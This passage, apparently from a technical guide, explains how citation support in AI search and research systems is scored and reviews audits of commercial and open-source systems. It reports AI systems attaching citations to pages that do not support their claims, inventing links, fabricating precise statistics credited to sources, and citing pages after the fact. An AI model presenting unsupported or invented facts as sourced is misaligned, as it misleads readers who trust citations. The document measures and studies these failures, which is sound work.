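Rashkin and colleagues agree that the quality of a source matters, but they want to measure it in a separate task to isolate attribution from everything else that makes an answer good. They expect developers to choose trustworthy sources, and describe checking a sentence against a known source as necessary but not sufficient. The separation also has practical advantages. An annotator can compare a sentence with a page in a minute or so, but can't find out in that time how many customers in Averton had no power. And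 if one score covered both, a developer couldn't tell whether a low score meant that the model misread good pages or accurately repeated bad ones.

The main objection is that readers don't make this distinction. Many take a citation as a sign that a statement is true, and may not open the page. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, though people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

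An AIS check would remove most of the random citations, since those pages wouldn't support the answers. It wouldn't catch a relevant page that is wrong, and citing that page would still make the answer more convincing. Developers can reduce the harm by labelling a sentence that passes the check "supported by the cited page" instead of "verified". Keeping "the utility said" in the sentence also helps, because readers who never open the page can still see that the count came from the utility.

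## Scoring citations automatically

Human annotation is slow, so developers usually give the job to software. Most scoring programs work in five steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims.
2. Decide which citations belong to each claim.
3. Fetch the cited pages.
4. Ask a judge model whether the pages support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

A *judge model* is a language model or classifier that decides whether a source supports a sentence. Developers make choices at every step of automatic scoring, and two reasonable sets of choices can give the same answer very different scores.

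### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two scores that much of the later work builds on. Its benchmark, ALCE, tests how well models answer questions with citations.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. The program joins all the passages a sentence cites and gives them to the judge as one text. The sentence scores 1 if this text fully supports it, and 0 if the text doesn't or if the sentence cites nothing.

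*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't "irrelevant". Let C be all the text cited for sentence s, and let φ(X, s) be 1 if the judge finds that text X supports s, and 0 otherwise. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other citations support the sentence without it (φ(C without c, s) = 1).

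Suppose the agent had written three sentences about Averton.

| Sentence | Cites | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| "After the storm, 4,200 customers in Averton were without power, the utility said." | Newspaper, outage API | The newspaper is enough alone; the API isn't |
| "Crews restored power by Tuesday morning." | National news site | The page doesn't support it |
| "Two schools stayed closed." | Nothing | There is nothing to judge |

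Recall is 1/3 because only the sentence about customers has full support. Precision is also 1/3 because only one of the three citations, the newspaper, scores 1. The API's reply scores 0 because it doesn't mention the storm and the newspaper fully supports the sentence without it. The national site scores 0 because the sentence citing it has no support.

The API citation's score of zero is harsh, since the API's reply confirms the number. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their automatic judge can't detect partial support. When they had people score citations, they counted a citation if it supported at least part of a sentence that its citations together fully supported. By that rule, precision here would be 2/3.

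The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses another rule. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that a sentence could cite up to 20 passages, so the judges read only the first to save labour. A citation scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. In the example, the judges would read the newspaper and the national site, so precision would be 1/2, while recall would still be 1/3.

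Changing the scoring rule can also change which system looks better. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same outputs with ALCE's metric and with a revised version. A small Llama 2 model had much higher precision than GPT-3.5 on ALCE's metric (61.6 versus 39.5) but slightly lower precision on the revised one (70.3 versus 72.3).

Citation recall and precision don't measure the quality of an answer. Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. This scored 98.7 on both recall and precision, but the copied text contained only 18.9% of the short answers it should have included, while ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%. Developers therefore need to report a measure of the answer's correctness and completeness alongside the citation score.

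### How the choices move the score

A scorer can check whole sentences or *atomic claims*, which each state a single fact. If a sentence has four facts and the source supports three of them, it scores 0 as a sentence and 3/4 as atomic claims. Longer sentences widen the gap. If 90% of a report's claims have support and the errors fall at random, only about 73% of its three-claim sentences will pass (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Comparing one system's claim score with another's sentence score is therefore misleading.

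When a program splits a sentence into claims, a claim may no longer make sense on its own. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements and sources from 14 datasets, then used a language model to remove unclear statements. It removed about 42% of the examples, including "This is not considered overpopulation". The splitting program should replace words like "this" with what they refer to.

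Gao and colleagues count every sentence in the score, because almost every sentence in their models' answers needed a citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to decide which sentences need a citation and leaves the rest out of the score. This keeps a friendly closing line from lowering the score, but the model can also wrongly leave out a claim that should have had a source.

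Some scores leave out uncited sentences. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested a small model on a laptop and measured the share of cited claims that had support. With one setting, 58% of cited claims had support, but 54% of the sentences cited nothing, which he reports separately. If uncited sentences counted as failures and each cited sentence held one claim, the score would be about 27%.

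**How far back a citation reaches.** Models often put one citation at the end of several sentences. Suppose an answer reads "A storm hit Averton on Monday. It brought down power lines. Afterwards, 4,200 customers were without power, the utility said", with a newspaper article cited at the end. The article mentions the storm and the customers but not the power lines.

If the citation covers only its own sentence, recall is 1/3 and the one citation passes. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) instead apply a citation to its own sentence and all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. The program then checks the newspaper against three sentences and finds support for two, so recall rises to 2/3 but the share of successful checks falls from 100% to 67%. Hirsch and colleagues have a language model decide from the meaning which citations belong to a sentence.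 This handles irregular writing better, but it adds another model that can make mistakes.

A program can count cited pages that won't load as failures or leave them out. If 10 of 100 cited pages refuse the request and 72 of the other 90 support their claims, the score is 72% with the refused pages counted as failures and 80% without them. Sites refused many of the requests in the test by Rao and colleagues, so the choice matters. Checking claims against a stored copy of the text the model received avoids the problem.

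An automatic judge that reads only the start of a long page can miss the evidence for a claim. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, about 800 words, when judging whether it is on the right topic. That is probably enough to identify the topic, but using the same limit to check whether a page supports particular claims would fail those whose evidence comes later. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by having models cite 100-word passages instead of whole pages.

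Chaganti's judge scores each section of the source separately and keeps the highest score. It can find a fact anywhere on the page, but may miss the support for a claim that depends on facts in different sections. If a long biography gave George Harrison's date of birth at the top and his album's release date at the bottom, no single section would be enough to work out his age when the album came out.

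His judge gives each claim a probability of being supported, and the claim passes if that probability is 0.5 or more. He repeated the scoring with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The scores changed, but not his main finding that showing the writing model more of each source increased the share of supported claims.

Onweller and colleagues test separately whether a cited page is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the facts. For GPT-5.4, 93.7% of citations passed on relevance but only 47.7% passed on facts, so an automatic judge that checks only relevance can rate poor citations as good.

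**Partial support.** In TREC's 2024 evaluation, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. To show how much partial support matters, the table gives the average score from each set of labels under three rules.

| Value of partial support | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 64% |
| 1 | 65% | 82% |

GPT-4o assigned "partial support" much more often than the assessors did, so the gap between their scores grows from 5 to 17 points as partial support gets more credit. AIS gives no credit for partial support, so scores based on it correspond to the top row.

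### How well judges agree with people

Developers can use an *entailment classifier* as the judge. These models are trained to detect whether one text follows from another, and they are usually small and need little compute. Developers can also give a general language model written instructions for the same task.

ALCE scores citations with a classifier called TRUE. Gao and colleagues had people judge a sample of the same answers, and TRUE agreed with them 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence's citations fully supported it (kappa 0.70). For individual citations, agreement was 77.6% (kappa 0.53). When TRUE flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66% of the time, largely because it can't detect partial support.

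Seo and colleagues compared a newer classifier, MiniCheck, with 12 general models. They scored each out of 100 on macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported statements, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. MiniCheck scored 81.2, the same as a general model more than four times its size. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 85.4 with instructions alone and 88.7 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Examples helped all but one of the general models.

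Much of the gap came from difficult material:

| Material | MiniCheck | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Mainly summaries and answers (AggreFact) | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Claims that combine several Wikipedia pages (Hover) | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| Complex material such as financial tables (CoverBench) | 59.3 | 75.1 |

A small classifier may therefore be good enough for plain sentences and short passages, but not for claims that take arithmetic or several pages to check. Training can narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues raised a small model's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0 by training it on extra examples that required combining documents. Onweller and colleagues report that even a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task scored only 80 on AttributionBench, an older test of the same skill.

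Agreement was much lower in TREC's 2024 evaluation, where GPT-4o gave the same label as NIST's assessors in 56% of cases. Part of the gap comes from TREC's use of three labels, because agreement rises to about 74% if partial support and no support are treated as one label.

The assessors also made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessors about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, while others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or rated a passage as partial support when it shared only the sentence's theme. These results make the 56% reflect less badly on GPT-4o, though one person's judgments don't settle who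 was right.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, also sided with GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence because language models often make similar mistakes, so a second model used to check the judge may repeat the judge's errors.

Automatic judges are better at ranking systems than at scoring single answers. In the 2024 evaluation, GPT-4o and the human assessors ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 would mean identical order). But their scores for one system on one topic often differed widely. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with longer questions and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B. An automatic score is therefore more useful for choosing between two systems than for deciding whether to trust a particular report.

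Hirsch and colleagues give their judge the harder task of deciding whether a sentence is sound, needs no citation, or has one of four faults. These categories distinguish invented statements from real findings with a missing or incomplete citation. Their program has GPT-5 mini copy out passages that may support the sentence, confirms that they appear word for word in the material the agent received, and then has the model test whether they do support it. The program matched the final human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two annotators working separately. With so few sentences, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

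### Ambiguous labels

A judge can lose points for disagreeing with a label that is wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues looked for such labels among the 1,749 examples left after filtering. They ran four large language models on all of them and used further automatic checks to pick out 344 for people to inspect. Of these, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16% of all the examples. Ambiguity can arise when the source has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000, or when the statement gives a person's full name but the source doesn't.

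Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the nine judges. MiniCheck fell from second, just ahead of o1, to fifth, and o1 rose to second. The cleaning may have favoured general language models, though. People inspected an example only if at least one of the four models gave an answer that differed from its label, so wrong labels that matched all four answers stayed in the test. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but other models may make similar errors.

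The models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be better at reading tables and combining information from different pages, but they can't remove the ambiguity in some examples. The two best models in the ranking agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. The people who inspected the 344 examples gave matching answers only 52.4% of the time in the first round.

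### Correcting for the judge's errors

A developer can estimate the true score if she knows two rates that describe how often the judge errs. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of supported claims that the judge passes, and *specificity*, t, is the share of unsupported claims that it fails.

Let p be the true share of supported claims. The judge correctly passes a share s of these and wrongly passes a share 1 − t of the others, so the observed pass rate is:

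o = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t)

Solving for p gives:

p = (o + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose s = 0.9, t = 0.8 and the judge passes 70% of claims. Then p = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.714. For 1,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 643 | 57 | 700 |
| Judge fails | 71 | 229 | 300 |
| Total | 714 | 286 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the claims that pass are unsupported, and about 24% of those that fail are supported. The corrected score is close to the observed one only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

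The judge's errors don't cancel out when most claims lack support. If the same judge passes 30% of claims, the share that are actually supported, p, is only 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge would pass 129 supported claims and 171 unsupported ones, so 57% of the claims that pass would be unsupported. A pass from this judge is therefore much weaker evidence in a careless report than in a careful one.

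The formula corrects only the total, so somebody would still have to read the sources to find which 57 of the 700 claims in the table are unsupported.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that s and t are the same for the new claims as for the claims used to measure them, but they often differ. MiniCheck's scores ranged from 59.3 to 89.8 on different material, so its error rates must vary with the material.

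Specificity depends on the kind of error. A judge will usually reject a page on another subject, but it may accept a claim about "homes" when the source is about "customers". If the test set contains mostly obvious errors and the report contains mostly subtle ones, the measured specificity will be too high. Sensitivity depends on how hard the evidence is to find, so a rate measured on 100-word passages may be too high for long pages.

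The published results are enough to calculate s and t for two of the judges, counting only full support as a pass. The table applies each judge's values to the same observed pass rate of 70%.

| Where s and t come from | s | t | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.90 | 0.80 | 71% |
| TRUE, from Gao and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.82 | 75% |
| GPT-4o, from Thakur and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.73 | 91% |

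If a developer scored the citations in her own reports with GPT-4o but used TRUE's error rates, her result could be off by 16 points. GPT-4o's error rates from TREC might not apply to her reports either.

Annotators whose labels are used to test a judge should not see its verdicts, because they will probably lean towards them. In part of the TREC evaluation, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement was 72% there, compared with 56% when they worked from scratch, and the corresponding rates were s = 0.86 and t = 0.79. The topics were different, which may explain some of the increase.

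Error rates can also change when a developer uses the judge to improve the system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE. On one set of questions, this raised citation recall from 75.3 to 83.9 as scored by TRUE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 as scored by human raters. Choosing the answers that TRUE rated highest also selected some that it had wrongly passed, so error rates measured on ordinary answers don't apply to answers chosen this way.

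The best remedy is to take a fairly large random sample of claims from the finished system's own reports, have people label them, and measure s and t on that sample. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand. If 30 of 100 sampled claims are unsupported and the judge catches 24 of them, the estimate of t is 0.8, but the true value could easily be between 0.66 and 0.94. Even if s and o were known exactly, an observed pass rate of 70% could then mean a true score between 64% and 76%.

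Wrong rates sometimes produce an impossible corrected score. If s = 0.9 and t = 0.8 but the judge passes 95% of claims, the corrected score is 107%. Most wrong rates produce a believable score, so a developer can't detect them unless she labels her own sample.

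## What audits of AI search and research systems have found

Researchers have used these methods to audit AI systems that people already use for search and research. In recent audits, most links open and lead to pages on the right subject, but those pages often don't support the statements that cite them. All the audited models date from before summer 2026, so newer ones may score differently.

### Two early audits

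The first two audits tested systems that companies have since replaced, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers by the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) standard. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

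Answers with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.96, though with only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspect this was because some engines copied text closely from web pages. Copied text matches its source but may have little to do with the question. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu adds that the engines had trouble combining information from several pages, as later audits also found.

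The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools. The center's staff gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

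Many links were also broken or invented. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. Some tools cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the original, which can make one article look like several sources. The staff ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the 60% figure isn't an error rate for ordinary questions.

### Medical answers and research reports

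In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup and used it to test seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported these results.

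The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If they were distributed randomly, an answer with five statements would have only a 17% chance of being fully supported, yet slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to check the others.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine search and deep research systems in August 2025 by asking each one 303 questions, some on matters of public debate and others contributed by experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For every answer, software filled in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. The first grid marks which sources a statement cites, and the second marks which sources a judge model found to support it.

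*Citation accuracy* is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second. A statement counts as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it, including those it doesn't cite. Suppose an answer lists Averton's newspaper and the outage API as sources, and its sentence about customers losing power after the storm cites only the API. The citation is inaccurate because the API's reply doesn't mention the storm, but the sentence still counts as supported because the newspaper supports it.

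| System | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |

Some of these numbers are hard to believe. A Perplexity report had about 30 statements, of which the judge considered about seven relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those seven had no support, most reports had no supported relevant statement. But each report had around six citations, more than half of them accurate, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Venkit and colleagues describe these as typically introductions and conclusions. For GPT-5 deep research, three different measures are all exactly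 87.5%, which would be an odd coincidence. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table.

The judge was also only moderately reliable, and its labels had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. The audit is reasonable evidence that citation accuracy differs widely between systems, and that GPT-5 cited much more accurately in deep research than in ordinary web search. Its figures for the share of unsupported statements need independent confirmation.

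### Working links, unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues published a larger comparison of models in May 2026. They ran 14 models as research agents with web search on 130 questions from two public test sets, and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table also shows how often each model produced a report with valid citations.

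| Model | Reports produced | Links working | Pages relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
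| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

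For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Someone who clicks a few links to check a report will usually find a real page about the right subject, and may stop there. To find the errors, they would have to look for the particular number or date on the page.

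Several scoring rules probably make the models look worse than they are. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. It also compared each claim with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail against both. The paper gives a limit of 5,000 characters per page only for the relevance judge. If the judge that checked facts had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence after that point on the page.

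The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, reviewed some of the judge's verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed with them. The sample may also be smaller than 130 questions per model, since success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30. With as few as 30 questions, a gap of a few points between two models means little. The difference between relevance and factual support is much harder to dismiss, since it exceeds 13 points for every model and reaches 48 for GPT-5 Mini.

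### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citations. They ran two of the models with seven different limits on tool calls, between 2 and 150. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
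| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's headline 42% drop is the average of these two falls, so it is also in percentage points. At every level, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant.

The paper doesn't report margins of error or the number of citations at each level. The scores at two calls could have come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude. At 150 calls, GPT-5.4 must have given at least 118 links for 99.2% of them to work, so its fall to 16.7% is too large to be due to chance. Claude's decline is less certain, although its score fell at five of the six steps.

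The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in front of it is more likely to mix up which fact came from where. The scoring rules could also cause some of it. An agent that has read more pages will probably write more sentences that combine them, and the judge tests those sentences against one page at a time. A model that cites less often as its reports get longer will also score worse, because each citation has to cover more sentences.

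The size of the effect may also depend on the questions and settings. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than it did here at any level above two calls, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than it did here at any level. The results give good reason not to assume that a report is more reliable because the agent read more pages. They don't show that developers should limit agents to two searches, since the resulting report may leave out most of what the reader needs.

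### Where citations get lost

Many deep research systems divide the work between several agents. *Searchers* find pages and summarize them or copy passages, *researchers* write notes from that material, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the final report. Facts and citations can get lost each time one agent rewrites another's text.

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for finding the agent responsible for an error. They applied it to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026. The method compares a sentence only with what its agent received, and sorts mistakes into four types. Suppose a researcher's notes for the Averton report contain three findings:

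- 4,200 customers were without power after the storm, citing the newspaper;
- crews restored power by Tuesday, citing the utility's website;
- two schools stayed closed, with no citation.

The orchestrator could then make any of these mistakes:

| Type of error | What the orchestrator writes |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Three schools stayed closed", which the notes don't support |
| Uncited input reliance | "Two schools stayed closed", which is in the notes but has no citation there |
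| Uncited output | "4,200 customers were without power", leaving out the citation to the newspaper |
| Insufficient citations | "4,200 customers were without power until crews restored it by Tuesday", citing only the newspaper |

To trace an error, the program starts with a sentence in the final report whose citations don't support it, and works backwards:

1. It compares the sentence with everything that the agent writing the report received.
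2. If it finds one of the four errors, it blames that agent and stops.
3. Otherwise, it finds the passages that the sentence relied on and the agents that wrote them.
4. It repeats the comparison for each of those agents until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

The program takes the web pages from the system's own log instead of fetching them again.

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 research questions. For each question, they first sampled up to 10 sentences or passages from each type of agent, whether or not the text reached the final report. The table shows how many contained a mistake.

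| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few mistakes when they worked from a single document. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time, while AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the pages a query returned, and its error rate is far higher. This fits Liu's 2023 comment that combining pages is difficult. The choice of model also matters, since TrajectoryKit's searcher did the same job as MS-Agent's with a different model and made many more mistakes.

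The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The program traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, 52.6% of those in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences but accounted for only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports.

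This difference arises partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report, and partly because the program works backwards and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the program attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of bad sentences in which the orchestrator made a mistake, and some of those sentences may have been wrong before they reached the orchestrator.

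A missing citation is also a less serious problem than an invented fact. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. Multiplying these figures by each system's share of failed sentences suggests that about 13% of AI-Q's sentences were hallucinated, compared with about 8% of MS-Agent's, even though MS-Agent's citation recall was only half as high. Both estimates may be too low, because the program can miss facts that an earlier agent invented.

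TrajectoryKit failed differently, with hallucinations making up 95% of its errors. Its orchestrator often attached precise, made-up statistics to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit still did about as well as MS-Agent on a standard measure of report quality, so a developer using only that measure would have missed the problem. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the difference in errors comes from TrajectoryKit's smaller model, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

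They then tested two repairs to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the passages the searchers had copied instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With copied passages | 69.7% | 94.1% |
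| With the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both repairs raised recall by about five points without noticeably changing the quality of the reports. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. About 30% of the sentences needing a citation still lacked support. After the instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%, so to reduce errors further, a developer would have to improve the researcher as well.

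### Right answers without support

AI systems can score much higher when audits measure whether answers are correct rather than whether citations support them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they turned new BBC articles in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Four chatbots answered between 90.4% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 95.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

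Some of that success came from the multiple-choice format. On one day in April, the researchers also asked questions without answer options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The questions were also unusually clear. Four leading chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a small false detail to the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of those questions correctly.

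Even with these cautions, the chatbots' accuracy is well above the support scores in the citation audits. The measures differ partly because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a support audit tests every cited claim in a long report. A system can also get a fact right and cite the wrong page for it. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Knowledge from training and clues in the questions can evidently produce a right answer without any source. The researchers counted citations but didn't test whether the cited pages supported the answers. They found no clear relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its responses, compared with 84.7% for the more accurate Gemini 3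 Pro.

The start-up Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the written answers that appear with its search results, for the New York Times in late 2025 and early 2026. It used 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

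Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi used its own model to judge support, and longer answers may score worse because each extra sentence could contain something unsupported. The newer model may also draw more answers from its training and rely less on the pages it links to, which a support check can't detect. Whatever the cause, readers who opened the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer.

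A page can also support an answer that is wrong. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. The models attributed 38.8% to failing to find relevant material, 32.7% to using a page on the same topic with different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the right page. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language page that gave the share as 10–12%, and answered 10%.

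A support check would have passed that answer. The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the BBC's article, so this one might be right under another definition of a merchant sailor. Substitutions like this were especially common in Hindi, where the chatbots averaged 79% accuracy, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

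A cited page may also be a poor source. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims on topics that attract misinformation. They measured how credible the cited pages were and, separately, how well those pages supported the answers. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. All four rarely cited unreliable sources, but when Qwen Chat cited at least one, about 60% of the facts in its answer rested on unreliable sources.

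## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A page can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. If a user asks for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then find and cite a page that gives the same answer. The citation passes a check of whether the page supports the answer, even though the answer didn't come from the page.

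Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They define *citation faithfulness* by three conditions. A citation is faithful if:

1. the cited document was among those the model received;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document had a causal effect on the statement.

A checker can test the first two conditions from the stored text. Testing the third requires an experiment, because the answer and the citation look the same whether or not the model used the page.

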